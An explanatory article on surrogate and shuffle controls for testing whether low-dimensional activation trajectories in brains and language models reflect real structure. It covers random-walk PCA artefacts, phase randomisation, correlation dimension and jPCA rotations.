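# Surrogate-data and shuffle controls for low-dimensional activation trajectories

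## Activation trajectories and the logic of a surrogate test

An activation trajectory is the ordered sequence of activation vectors that a neural network passes through while it processes an input. Each entry of a vector belongs to one unit of the network. In a biological network the entry is usually a neuron's firing rate, and in an artificial network it is one coordinate of a layer's output. Networks have hundreds or thousands of units, so researchers project the sequence into two or three dimensions before they plot it. The plots often show smooth curves, loops or spirals, which can look like signs of a computation. To test that interpretation, the analyst measures a statistic on the real trajectory and on surrogates, which are artificial datasets that share chosen features of the real one and are otherwise random. The analyst then checks whether the real value is unusual compared with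 the surrogate values.

### Recording and projecting a trajectory

The steps of a trajectory are moments in time in a brain recording, but in a language model they can also be token positions, sentences or layers. A path over layers is a different object from a path over tokens. *Representations in Motion* (2026) follows single prompts through the layers of a language model and projects the activation vector at each layer onto three directions. One of these is the difference between the model's mean activations when it follows an instruction to be honest and when it follows an instruction to lie. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, step through a text token by token. They use pre-trained word vectors, with one fixed vector per word, rather than the activations of a running network, but the algebra is the same.

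Most experiments yield many trajectories, one for each condition, which may be a stimulus, task setting or prompt. The data form a three-way array X, where X(t, n, c) is the activation of unit n at step t in condition c, with T steps, N units and C conditions. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* treats recordings from visual and motor cortex as a third-order tensor of this kind. An analyst can build a control by scrambling any of the three axes, and each choice destroys different structure in the data.

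The most common projection is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which the activation vectors vary most. PCA stacks the vectors from all steps and conditions into R = T × C rows, subtracts their mean x̄, and forms the covariance matrix across units, S = (1/R) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. The eigenvectors of S are the PCA axes, and each eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along its axis. The share of variance that the first two axes explain is (λ₁ + λ₂) divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Projecting every centred vector onto those two axes gives the plotted points, which form an embedding of the trajectory (unrelated to a language model's token embeddings). Learned projections such as CEBRA instead use a neural network to output the low-dimensional coordinates directly. PCA ignores the order of the rows, so the plot shows the order of the steps only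 after someone connects the points in sequence.

### The test in steps

Surrogate testing comes from nonlinear time-series analysis, where physicists wanted to know whether an irregular signal called for chaos theory. Schreiber and Schmitz (2000), in *Surrogate time series*, describe the aim as finding the least interesting explanation that the data cannot rule out. Their opening example is a signal with sudden bursts, which they made by running a linear process, in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, and cubing the output. The bursts might be mistaken for neurons synchronising now and then. But a surrogate with the same distribution of values and the same autocorrelation (the similarity of a signal to itself a few steps later) bursts in the same way, so the bursts are not evidence of any further structure.

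The procedure for a trajectory runs as follows.

1. Choose a test statistic, a single number such as the variance explained by two axes or the curvature of the path. Schreiber and Schmitz require the analyst to choose it without consulting the data, because a statistic tuned to the real data puts the surrogates at a disadvantage. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls the general fault "double dipping": selecting and testing on the same dataset.
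2. State the null hypothesis as a list of features to keep. It might read: each unit has this mean and this autocorrelation, and everything else is random.
3. Generate m surrogates that have those features. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) adds that each should be as long as the original series, since short series bring problems of their own.
4. Refit the embedding on every surrogate and recompute the statistic. Axes fitted to the real data maximise the variance of the real data, and surrogates projected onto them would lose before the comparison began. *CANNs* (2026), a software toolkit for studying continuous attractor networks, reruns its entire chain of preprocessing and topological analysis on each shuffled dataset for this purpose.
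5. Count the surrogates that match or exceed the data. If there are b of them, then p = (1 + b)/(1 + m).

The formula holds because, if the null hypothesis is true, the real dataset is one more draw from the same source as the surrogates, so its rank among the m + 1 datasets is equally likely to take any value. The chance that b or fewer surrogates rank ahead of it is therefore (1 + b)/(1 + m). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this is exact for permutations, and shows that the added 1 counts the original ordering as one of the permutations.

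Many analysts use b/m instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this understates the p-value by about 1/m, which is often enough to matter. With 20 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, b/m declares a result significant when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21 (9.5 per cent) under the null hypothesis. In the paper's larger example, from genomics, 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes with no real effect yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero, and they stay at zero under any correction for multiple testing. Running the same trajectory test on every layer of a model, or on every pair of PCA axes, creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

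It also follows that p cannot be smaller than 1/(m + 1). *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which shuffles word-category labels 20 times at each training checkpoint of a small language model, notes that its p-values cannot fall below 1/21, about 0.048, and treats the shuffles only as a check for confounds. With 99 surrogates the minimum is 0.01, which means that no surrogate value was as extreme as the real one but doesn't show how large the gap was. It helps to plot the surrogate values beside the real one. Converting the gap into standard deviations is riskier because, as Schreiber and Schmitz warn, that assumes a Gaussian distribution, which many such statistics do not have.

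### Three nulls that share the name "time shuffle"

A small example shows how much depends on step 2. It has one condition, six time steps and two units that rise and fall together. The table gives the recorded data and one surrogate of each of three types. For each, it also gives the correlation between the units, the share of variance on the first PCA axis, and the length of the path through the plane of the two units.

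| Dataset | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Correlation | Variance on first axis | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 7.1 |
| Joint time shuffle | 2 0 3 1 2 1 | 2 0 3 1 2 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 12.7 |
| Independent time shuffle | 2 0 3 1 2 1 | 1 2 2 0 1 3 | −0.09 | 55% | 11.7 |
| Independent circular shifts | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 1 0 1 2 3 2 | 0.45 | 73% | 7.1 |

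A joint time shuffle reorders whole activation vectors, applying the same permutation to every unit. The covariance matrix is a sum over vectors, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The shuffle therefore preserves the covariance, the PCA axes, the variance on each axis and the distribution of values along each axis, as Degli Esposti and Montemurro prove for their word paths. This makes any test of variance explained against a joint shuffle uninformative. Every surrogate has the same variance explained as the data, so b equals m and p is 1 for any dataset.

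A joint shuffle can test a statistic that depends on order, such as the path length in the table. Degli Esposti and Montemurro use a statistic based on the gaps between tokens. For each PCA axis, they mark the tokens whose projections fall in the top 5 per cent, then divide the standard deviation of the gaps between marked tokens by their mean. Independent random events at that rate would give about 0.975. Across 28 literary and scientific texts, with 20 axes per text, the original order gave a higher value than the shuffled order in every case.

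A joint shuffle is a weak control because its null hypothesis is that successive vectors are independent draws. Neighbouring points on a smooth trajectory are never independent, so almost any smooth path will score as smoother than its shuffled copies. Schreiber and Schmitz remark that independence is not an interesting hypothesis for most time series.

An independent time shuffle gives each unit its own permutation. It keeps each unit's set of values but removes the autocorrelation within units and, apart from chance remnants, the covariance across them. With this shuffle, variance explained becomes a meaningful statistic, but a rejection may mean only that some units are correlated.

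Independent circular shifts disrupt the data less. The analyst shifts each unit's signal in time by its own random amount and wraps the end round to the start. According to *CANNs*, this preserves each neuron's autocorrelation and distribution of firing rates but breaks the precise alignment between neurons. The last row of the table shows both effects: the path is exactly as long as before, but the first axis has lost about a quarter of its variance. The recorded path runs out and back along a straight line, whereas the surrogate path goes round a thin rectangle. A one-step lag between two otherwise identical units is enough to produce a loop.

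The example is small enough to list every possible surrogate and compute exact p-values for the recorded 100 per cent. Under the joint shuffle, p is 1. Under the independent shuffle, unit 2 has 180 distinct arrangements relative to unit 1. Two of these put all the variance on one axis, namely the recorded arrangement and its mirror image, in which unit 2 falls as unit 1 rises, so p = 2/180, or about 0.01. Circular shifts allow only six relative positions, including the recorded one, and a shift of three steps also produces the mirror image, so p = 2/6, or about 0.33. The p-value for the same data and statistic therefore depends on the type of shuffle, and if a paper reports only "a time shuffle", readers cannot tell which one it used.

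Circular shifts can introduce a jump where the end of a series is joined to its beginning. The triangular signal in the example avoids this because it ends close to where it began, but a steady climb from 0 to 5 becomes 5 0 1 2 3 4 after one step, with a drop from 5 to 0 that the original lacks. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* notes that, for slowly drifting recordings, rotation preserves the circular autocorrelation exactly but preserves the ordinary autocorrelation only to the extent that the end of the series leads into its beginning. This caveat matters for trajectories over tokens or layers because they often drift from one region to another. Mismatched ends also cause problems for phase-randomised surrogates, which keep a signal's power spectrum and randomise its phases.

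### What a rejected null leaves standing

Rejecting a null hypothesis excludes only that hypothesis. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) points out that such a test can rule out descriptions of the data but cannot establish one. A failure to reject is even weaker evidence, because the statistic may be insensitive to the structure in question.

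Degli Esposti and Montemurro's work on word paths shows how an investigation proceeds under this rule. Written texts have long-range correlations in how common or rare their successive words are. A word shuffle destroys these correlations along with all other order, so the clustering in the original texts could have come from them. Degli Esposti and Montemurro therefore built a second surrogate, which also reordered the same words but reproduced the long-range correlation of the original. The texts were more clustered than this surrogate too, in every case. This rules out word frequencies, alone or combined with these correlations, as a full explanation of the clustering. Neither surrogate keeps grammatical word order, so the two tests can't determine how much of the clustering is due to grammar.

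For a plotted path that someone wants to call a computation, the explanations to get past fall into four groups.

The projection method may have produced the trajectory's shape. PCA finds high-variance directions in any data, and the analyst also chooses the smoothing, the rescaling and the number of axes to keep. Humphries shows that in neuroscience, such innocuous-looking choices in dimension reduction can make either of two opposing principles about neural activity appear true. Refitting the embedding on every surrogate guards against this, because a shape that comes from the method alone will also appear in the surrogates.

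Simple statistics of the data may be enough to explain smooth, low-dimensional trajectories, since autocorrelation makes paths smooth and covariance across units makes them low-dimensional. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression in language models, compared the number of PCA axes needed to hold 99 per cent of the variance in real trajectories and in a random walk. In models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real trajectories needed 0.82 to 0.89 times as many axes as the random walk, so the paper attributes much of the low dimensionality to generic random-walk geometry. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the real trajectories needed more axes than the random walk, 82.8 against 51.3. Tensor maximum entropy surrogates match means and covariances across times, units and conditions at once, so a single null covers explanations of this kind.

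The architecture and the input may produce the path before the network has learned anything. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so neighbouring layers resemble each other even before training, and an input that changes gradually can produce a gradual path in an untrained network. Shuffling the recorded activations cannot rule this out, so the relevant comparison is with a network whose weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods return plausible explanations of such networks, and describes the hardest cases as those where an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network.

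Last, training may have put real structure into the activations that the network does not use. A probe, a small classifier fitted to read some property off the activations, detects what they encode. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists inferring what the network computes from such a result as a mismatch between measurement and claim. Drawing that inference from a trajectory plot has the same problem. No surrogate made from the recordings can show whether the network uses the trajectory, however many features it keeps, because that depends on how the output would change if the path were different. Testing this requires intervening on the activations themselves.

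Even a broad set of controls may support only a modest conclusion. In *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, Jia (2026) used the activations of eight language models to predict brain recordings from people listening to speech. Jia compared each prediction score with the strongest of several controls, including circular shifts, shuffled token order and permuted layer labels. Only 67 of 432 combinations in two of the datasets passed. Removing particular language features from the models often changed the scores, but not selectively enough to meet the study's criterion for a specific computation. Jia therefore claims only that the activations are useful predictors of brain activity, not that the brain and the models compute alike.

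## Random walks and coloured noise that look like structured paths

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. A two-dimensional walk looks like a tangle when plotted, but a walk in thousands of dimensions, projected onto its first two PCA axes, is a smooth arc with a single bend. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) explain why in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They were studying the path that a network's parameters take during training, which other researchers had plotted with PCA, but the mathematics holds for any sequence of vectors, including an activation trajectory.

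### Why PCA turns a random walk into cosines

Let the walk start at zero and take n steps in d dimensions, with xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. The steps ξₜ are independent, have zero mean and, after rescaling, an expected squared length of 1. PCA usually starts from the d × d covariance matrix, but the n × n matrix of inner products between positions has the same non-zero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors directly give each component's time course.

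When d is much larger than n, independent steps are almost orthogonal and almost equal in length. The inner product of xₛ and xₜ is then roughly proportional to the number of steps the two positions share, min(s, t). Every such walk therefore has nearly the same matrix of inner products, and so nearly the same PCA plot.

After centring, an eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ satisfies

−(uₜ₊₁ − 2uₜ + uₜ₋₁) = uₜ/λ,

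with zero slope at both ends. This is the discrete form of the equation for a vibrating string with free ends, and for a long walk its solutions are cosines:

uₖ(t) ∝ cos(πkt/n), with λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²).

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive these formulas differently. They show that the matrix that converts positions into steps is nearly circulant. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors are Fourier modes.

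The eigenvalues of the centred matrix add up to about n²/6, so component k holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component holds 61 per cent, the second 15 and the third 7. The first 12 together hold about 95 per cent, and the first 66 about 99 per cent. (An intermediate formula in the paper divides by the total for the uncentred matrix, which would make the shares add up to only a third. The paper gets the correct constant by requiring them to add up to 1.) The trajectories of the largest model in *Progressive Cramming* needed more than 66 axes to reach 99 per cent, so they were less concentrated than even a very long random walk.

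Component k completes k/2 cycles over the walk. A plot of any two components is therefore a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Up to scale, the first two components are x = cos θ and y = ½ cos 2θ, where θ runs from 0 to π. Since cos 2θ = 2x² − 1, the curve is y = x² − ½, an arc of a parabola. The path moves in one direction along the first axis and reverses direction along the second at the halfway point. A reader can easily see an early, a middle and a late stage in such a plot. The second and third components together give a curve that crosses itself once and encloses a loop.

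Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the result by simulating 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the projected paths closely matched the predicted curves. The steps need a finite covariance whose rank is much larger than the number of steps, but they don't have to be Gaussian or equally variable in every direction. With fewer dimensions, the curve becomes rougher, but the first component tends to explain even more of the variance, and it explains all the variance in one dimension.

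Several variants of the walk behave similarly. Momentum, where each step carries over part of the last one, leaves the variance shares unchanged for very long walks and concentrates more of the variance in the leading components for shorter ones. A constant drift dominates the first component, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the pattern with drift resembled the parameter paths of two image classifiers during training.

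They also analysed a walk with a pull towards the origin, xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ. In high dimensions, this walk first spreads out like an ordinary random walk and then wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the origin, 1/√(α(2 − α)). With α = 0.01, that distance is about 7 step lengths, which an ordinary random walk reaches after about 50 steps. A recording shorter than that will look much like a random walk, even though the activations are bounded.

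### Oscillations from smoothness and from shifts

Random walks are one example of smooth signals, and other smooth signals can also produce oscillating components even when no unit oscillates. If many units each have a smooth time course, and the correlation between two moments depends only on how far apart they are, then the covariance matrix across time has constant diagonals and its eigenvectors are approximately sines and cosines. Because the time courses are smooth, the slowest of these account for most of the variance.

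In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) proved that smoothness and shifts in time can each produce oscillating components from data that do not oscillate. Ordinary cross-validation does not detect them, because held-out data from the same source are just as smooth.

Preprocessing can add smoothness to a trajectory. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, filtered spike trains with a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds and sampled the filtered signal every 10 milliseconds, which is normal practice for firing rates. White noise put through that filter would have a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring samples. A surrogate generated from the raw spikes therefore has to go through the same filter before being compared with the data.

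Random time shifts can produce sinusoidal principal components through a related mechanism. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) drew 50 random values, repeated each five times to make one jagged signal, and built a dataset from 1,000 copies of it, each circularly shifted by a random amount. The principal components were sine and cosine waves because random circular shifts make the covariance between two time points depend only on the lag between them, whatever the original signal was. Repeating the values matters only because it puts more power into low frequencies, so the slow waves come first.

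The shifts can also be small. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys comparing two vibrations, Kobak and colleagues noticed that the second and third components related to the monkey's decision looked like the first and second time derivatives of the leading one. The 832 neurons came from many sessions, and the onset of a response varies from session to session. Suppose that every neuron follows the same signal z(t), with its own strength aᵢ and a small time offset τᵢ. A Taylor expansion gives

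yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t).

The population activity is therefore approximately **a** z(t) + **b** z′(t), where **b** has entries aᵢτᵢ. If **a** and **b** are orthogonal, the covariance matrix is approximately **aa**ᵀ⟨z²⟩ + **bb**ᵀ⟨(z′)²⟩, where angle brackets denote time averages. PCA then returns two components even though the neurons share only one signal.

If a Gaussian bump has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the neurons have equal strength, and their offsets have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, the artefactual derivative component has about an eighth of the variance of the real one. Plotting the bump against its derivative gives a closed loop that starts and ends at the origin. The one-step lag in the two-unit example above had the same effect.

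In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) conclude more generally that very different datasets can have similar principal components, because very different signals can share a low-frequency profile. An oscillating component is therefore poor evidence of where it came from. Economists face a similar problem with slowly changing series such as prices. In *Spurious Relationships in High Dimensional Systems with Strong or Mild Persistence*, Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) examine how such persistence affects the eigenvalues of large covariance matrices and stress how serious the resulting spurious relationships can be.

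### Turning points that still carry information

Not every plot that resembles a Lissajous curve should be discarded. The random-walk result predicts that the second component turns at the midpoint when all steps have the same typical length, and that the bend moves if the typical step length changes along the walk.

If a high-dimensional random walk takes steps four times as long during the first fifth of the recording as afterwards, the second principal component turns at the 20 per cent mark, exactly where the pace changes, and the plot is still a smooth arc. This result comes from the eigenvector equation, which can be solved exactly in the limit of many steps. PCA can therefore place the bend near a real transition when a process changes rapidly in one stage and slowly in the next.

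The position of the bend is therefore more informative than its existence. A uniform random walk would turn at the midpoint, so a turn elsewhere suggests a change of pace. An independent measurement, such as the point at which the network's error starts to rise, can confirm that something happened there. But the steps in the example have random directions throughout, so the bend shows where the activations changed speed without identifying a computation.

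### A joint shuffle that rejects a pure random walk

An analyst who suspects that a smooth arc is an artefact may first try a joint time shuffle, with path length as the test statistic. Suppose the trajectory is a pure random walk of the size that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated, with 1,000 positions in 10,000 dimensions and steps of length 1.

The recorded path has 999 steps, so its length is about 999. In high dimensions, positions i and j are about √|i − j| apart. The joint shuffle puts the positions in random order, so consecutive positions are on average (8/15)√1000, or about 16.9, apart. This makes the shuffled path about 16,800 long, and its length varies by only about 200 from one shuffle to the next. None of 99 shuffles will have a length close to the recorded one, so p = 0.01.

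A shuffle test correctly rejects the hypothesis that successive positions in a random walk are independent draws, but this does not show that the path is directed toward a goal or even has a preferred direction. Shuffling changes only the order of the points, so on a PCA plot they still lie on the same parabola, but the line connecting them changes from a smooth arc to a tangle of crossing lines.

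Switching to variance explained and an independent time shuffle of each unit doesn't help. The first axis explains 61 per cent of the variance in the recorded walk, but roughly 0.2 per cent after the shuffle, when no direction stands out. The test rejects again, although the walk's units were never coordinated, because each unit was smooth and the shuffle removed the smoothness. A useful null for this question has to preserve the smoothness of each unit.

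### Randomising the phases

Phase randomisation keeps a signal's smoothness by working on its frequencies instead of its time points. Any series of n values is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. To make a surrogate of one unit's signal:

1. Take the discrete Fourier transform of the signal, which gives a complex number, Aₓ exp(iφₓ), for each frequency x.
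2. Keep every amplitude Aₓ and leave the zero-frequency term alone, since it holds the mean.
3. Replace each phase φₓ with a random angle between 0 and 2π. Give the matching negative frequency the opposite angle, so that the result is a series of real numbers.
4. Apply the inverse transform.

The squared amplitudes make up the power spectrum, which contains the same information as the circular autocorrelation. The surrogate therefore has exactly the same circular autocorrelation as the original, but everything that depended on the alignment of the waves is scrambled. A sharp peak, for example, usually disappears because it needs many waves to crest together.

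With many units, the analyst also has to decide whether all units share the same random angles. Independent phases give each unit its own set, which destroys the relations between units. Shared phases add the same random angle to every unit's phase at a given frequency. This preserves the phase differences between units and thus their correlations at every lag, so a steady rotation in which one unit follows another is also preserved. Prichard and Theiler (1994) introduced the shared-phase version in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*.

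The two-unit example from the previous section shows the difference. Its triangular signal combines a strong wave with a period of six steps and a weak wave that alternates at every step. The surrogates below shift the phase of the strong wave by 90 degrees in both units or, when the phases are independent, by 90 degrees in one unit and 165 in the other.

| Dataset | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Correlation | Variance on first axis |
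|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 0 1 2 3 2 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Shared phases | 1.3 2.8 2.5 1.7 0.2 0.5 | 1.3 2.8 2.5 1.7 0.2 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Independent phases | 1.3 2.8 2.5 1.7 0.2 0.5 | 2.6 2.6 1.0 0.4 0.4 2.0 | 0.28 | 64% |

Shifting phases by the same random amounts in every unit preserves the covariance matrix across units exactly, so variance explained cannot distinguish the data from the surrogates. The same is true of a joint time shuffle. If the phases are instead randomized independently for each unit, variance explained can test whether the units are more coordinated than separate signals of the same smoothness would be.

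Smooth signals can often line up by chance. If the strong wave in this example takes a random phase in each unit, the first axis holds at least 95 per cent of the variance in about 24 per cent of draws. An independent time shuffle would make the same alignment look much rarer, because it treats the six smooth values as if they were independent of one another.

Phase randomisation does not keep the distribution of values. A sum of many waves with random phases is roughly Gaussian, so a neuron that is silent most of the time and occasionally fires in bursts gets a surrogate with negative firing rates. The iterative amplitude-adjusted Fourier transform (IAAFT), which Schreiber and Schmitz developed, deals with this by alternating between two corrections:

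1. Store the original values in sorted order, along with the original Fourier amplitudes.
2. Start from a random shuffle of the values.
3. Transform the current series, replace its amplitudes with the stored ones, keep its phases, and transform back. The spectrum is now right, but the values are slightly wrong.
4. Replace the largest value with the largest stored value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The values are now right, but the spectrum is slightly wrong.
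5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the order of the values stops changing.

An IAAFT run that ends on step 4 has exactly the original values and approximately the original spectrum, which makes it the right control for Schreiber and Schmitz's cubed signal. Standard IAAFT treats each unit separately, but a multivariate version adds a constraint on the phases to keep the relations between units as well.

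### The stationary null and the trouble with drift

The null hypothesis behind phase randomisation is that the data come from a stationary linear Gaussian process. Linear means that each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise, Gaussian means that the noise is normally distributed, and stationary means that the statistics stay the same throughout the recording. The IAAFT null also allows a fixed distortion of the process's values, such as cubing. A failure of any of these assumptions, not only linearity, can lead to rejection.

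For activation trajectories, stationarity is the assumption most likely to fail. The discrete Fourier transform treats a recording as one period of a repeating signal, so it includes the jump from the last point back to the first. In a random walk, the squared length of that jump is about equal to the sum of the squared lengths of all the recorded steps. Phase randomisation spreads the jump's power over the whole surrogate, which doubles the average squared step. With independent phases in high dimensions, the surrogate path is about 41 per cent longer than the real one, so the random walk appears significantly smoother than its surrogates, even though they are meant to preserve smoothness.

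Variance explained also fails as a test statistic. The surrogates are periodic, so their slowest wave completes one full cycle. Their two leading components are a sine and a cosine at this frequency, each with about 30 per cent of the variance. The random walk's first component completes only half a cycle and has 61 per cent of the variance. On a PCA plot, the surrogates form circles while the data form an open arc. A test on the first axis rejects the null hypothesis decisively, but only because the path ended somewhere other than where it began.

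An analyst can trim a single signal until its ends match, but no single cut will match the ends of thousands of units at once. One alternative is to keep the low-frequency phases. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates* randomises only the high-frequency phases, because tests with ordinary surrogates too easily detect nonlinearity in non-stationary signals that have none. Another alternative is to shuffle the steps instead of the positions. The analyst computes each xₜ − xₜ₋₁, puts these vectors in random order, and adds them up from the same starting point, so the surrogate has the same steps and endpoint as the data. For a random walk with independent, identically distributed steps, the test is exact. Step shuffling also suits the residual stream of a transformer, which is a sum of steps across layers.

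### Coloured noise that passes for chaos

Theiler and colleagues introduced surrogate data because they were worried about noise that looks structured. In the 1980s, researchers in many fields looked for chaos in irregular recordings by estimating the correlation dimension of a trajectory. Let C(ε) be the fraction of pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other. If C(ε) grows in proportion to ε^D at small distances, D is the correlation dimension. Doubling ε doubles the number of neighbours when points are spread along a line, so D = 1, and quadruples it when they are spread over a flat sheet, so D = 2. Chaotic systems often settle onto an attractor, a bounded set of states, with a low and fractional dimension. White noise fills whatever space it occupies, so a low, finite estimate seemed to distinguish chaos from noise.

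Coloured noise, in which some frequencies are stronger than others, can have a finite correlation dimension even though it is random. *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra* (Osborne and Provenzale, 1989) showed this for random signals with suitable spectra. A high-dimensional random walk shows why. Its positions at steps i and j are about √|i − j| apart, so they lie within ε of each other when |i − j| is at most about ε². The number of such pairs grows as ε², so the correlation dimension is 2, even though the walk occupies thousands of dimensions and follows no deterministic rule.

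All of those close pairs are close in time. Theiler (1986), in *Spurious dimension from correlation algorithms applied to limited time-series data*, therefore recommended leaving out pairs separated by fewer than a minimum number of steps. For the random walk, this removes the close pairs, so the apparent dimension of 2 disappears.

Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) proposed a more general remedy in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*. The analyst estimates the dimension of the data and of surrogates generated by a linear process with the same spectrum. If the values are similar, the spectrum is enough to explain the estimate. Theiler and colleagues applied this method to measurements of superfluids, brain waves and sunspots. A significant difference would rule out stationary linear noise with that spectrum, but it would not establish chaos.

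### Correlation dimension in a language model

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, apply the older method to the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small language model trained to write out its reasoning. Each trajectory is a sequence of 1,536-dimensional activation vectors from a fixed layer, one for each newly generated token. They use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each run is deterministic.

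They report that first-layer states scale much like random vectors, except that repeated tokens produce points that coincide exactly. In the last layer, they describe the scaling of C(ε) as consistent with low-dimensional deterministic chaos. When they instead sample tokens randomly at a temperature of 0.6, the last-layer pattern breaks up and the first layer stays largely the same.

Jaca and colleagues used no surrogate data for this analysis. They compared last-layer states with a baseline of random vectors, which rules out the possibility that the states are scattered through the space like unrelated draws. That was already unlikely, since neighbouring tokens share most of their context. The comparison does not rule out coloured noise with the same autocorrelation and the same covariance across coordinates. A random walk would also differ from the baseline and give a low dimension. The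 paper includes Brownian motion, the continuous form of a random walk, among its example recurrence plots (charts of when a trajectory comes close to its earlier positions), but not in the dimension analysis.

The correlation sum in the paper also counts every pair of distinct points, including neighbours in time. Smoothness in the last layer could therefore lower the dimension estimate in the way Theiler described. A joint time shuffle could not reveal this, because the sum, like variance explained, does not depend on the order of the points.

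A low estimate is also hard to avoid with trajectories of this length. Even a trajectory that filled the model's 3,096-token window would have only about 4.8 million pairs of points. Over a tenfold range of distances, C(ε) can rise at most from one pair to all of them, which limits the average slope to log₁₀(4.8 million), or about 6.7. Jaca and colleagues emphasise that the effective dimension is orders of magnitude below 1,536, but any estimate from a scaling range that wide would have to be. They acknowledge that the value depends on the choice of distance metric, and treat it as an indicator of deterministic structure instead of a precise fractal dimension.

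The sampling comparison is more interesting because it changes the process that generates the trajectory, but it also changes the text. Jaca and colleagues found that lists and repeated templates bring the hidden states back through similar regions. If greedy decoding produces more repetition than sampling, it will also produce more pairs of nearby states, which would change the scaling even if the states had no chaotic attractor. Comparing greedy and sampled texts with similar amounts of repetition would help distinguish the effect of repetition from that of a chaotic attractor.

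A surrogate test would generate multivariate IAAFT copies of the last-layer trajectory, which keep the correlations between coordinates, and recompute C(ε) on each copy, leaving out pairs close in time. If the copies gave the same scaling, linear correlations and the distribution of values would be enough to explain it. A difference would be harder to interpret, because generated text is unlikely to be stationary. The recurrence plots in the paper contain blocks where the trajectory stays in one region before moving abruptly to another. These moves often coincide with changes of topic, which alone could cause the test to reject the null hypothesis.

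The paper's evidence for sensitivity to small changes comes from separate experiments, in which Jaca and colleagues slightly perturbed the prompt's input vectors and compared the resulting runs. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs produced identical tokens for a while, then separated quickly once their tokens differed. When the model could attend only to the current token, the runs did not diverge. These interventions show that a tiny difference can persist before it changes the output. But the distance between runs grew in jumps, and the exponential curves that would define a rate of chaotic divergence generally fitted poorly.

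## Rotations in motor cortex and the shuffles used to test them

When a monkey reaches for a target, the trajectory of its motor cortex activity follows part of a circle. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012) recorded from motor and premotor cortex in four monkeys and traced the activity over time for each type of reach. The trajectories all turned in the same direction, even when the reaches went opposite ways. The researchers had not expected this, because reaching isn't rhythmic. The dispute that followed was largely about which shuffles could test the finding.

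Churchland and colleagues took the rotations as evidence for the dynamical view in an older disagreement about motor cortex. On the representational view, each neuron's firing rate is a function of movement parameters such as hand velocity or target position. On the dynamical view, the population's current state and external input determine how its activity changes: ṙ = f(r) + u(t), where r is the vector of firing rates, ṙ is its rate of change and u is external input. Preparation sets the starting state, and activity during movement evolves from there, much as a pendulum swings from its release point.

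### How jPCA finds a rotation

The axes of greatest variance need not line up with a rotation, so Churchland and colleagues developed jPCA, which searches for rotation within the leading principal components:

1. Average each neuron's firing rate over repeated trials of each condition, smooth it, and rescale it so that the most active neurons do not dominate.
2. At each time step, subtract each neuron's mean over all conditions. This leaves only the differences between conditions.
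3. Use PCA to reduce the data to six components, which gives a state x(t) for each condition.
4. Estimate the rate of change ẋ from the differences between neighbouring time steps.
5. Fit ẋ = Mx by least squares, with M restricted to skew-symmetric matrices, for which Mᵀ = −M.
6. The eigenvalues of M come in imaginary pairs, ±iω. Plot the data in the plane that belongs to the largest pair.

A skew-symmetric M allows only rotation. For any state x, xᵀMx = 0, so the velocity Mx is perpendicular to x and the state's distance from the origin stays constant. In six dimensions, such a matrix has 15 free parameters, compared with 36 for an unrestricted matrix, and describes rotations in three perpendicular planes.

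The fit returns a "most rotational" plane for any dataset, however weak the rotation, so a plot of that plane should come with a measure of the rotation's strength. One option is the angle between x and ẋ, which is near 90 degrees for rotation and near 0 or 180 for growth or shrinkage. Another is the R² of the skew-symmetric fit divided by the R² of an unrestricted fit. A ratio of 0.8 means that rotation accounts for 80% of the change that a linear rule can predict, which may be only a small part of the total change.

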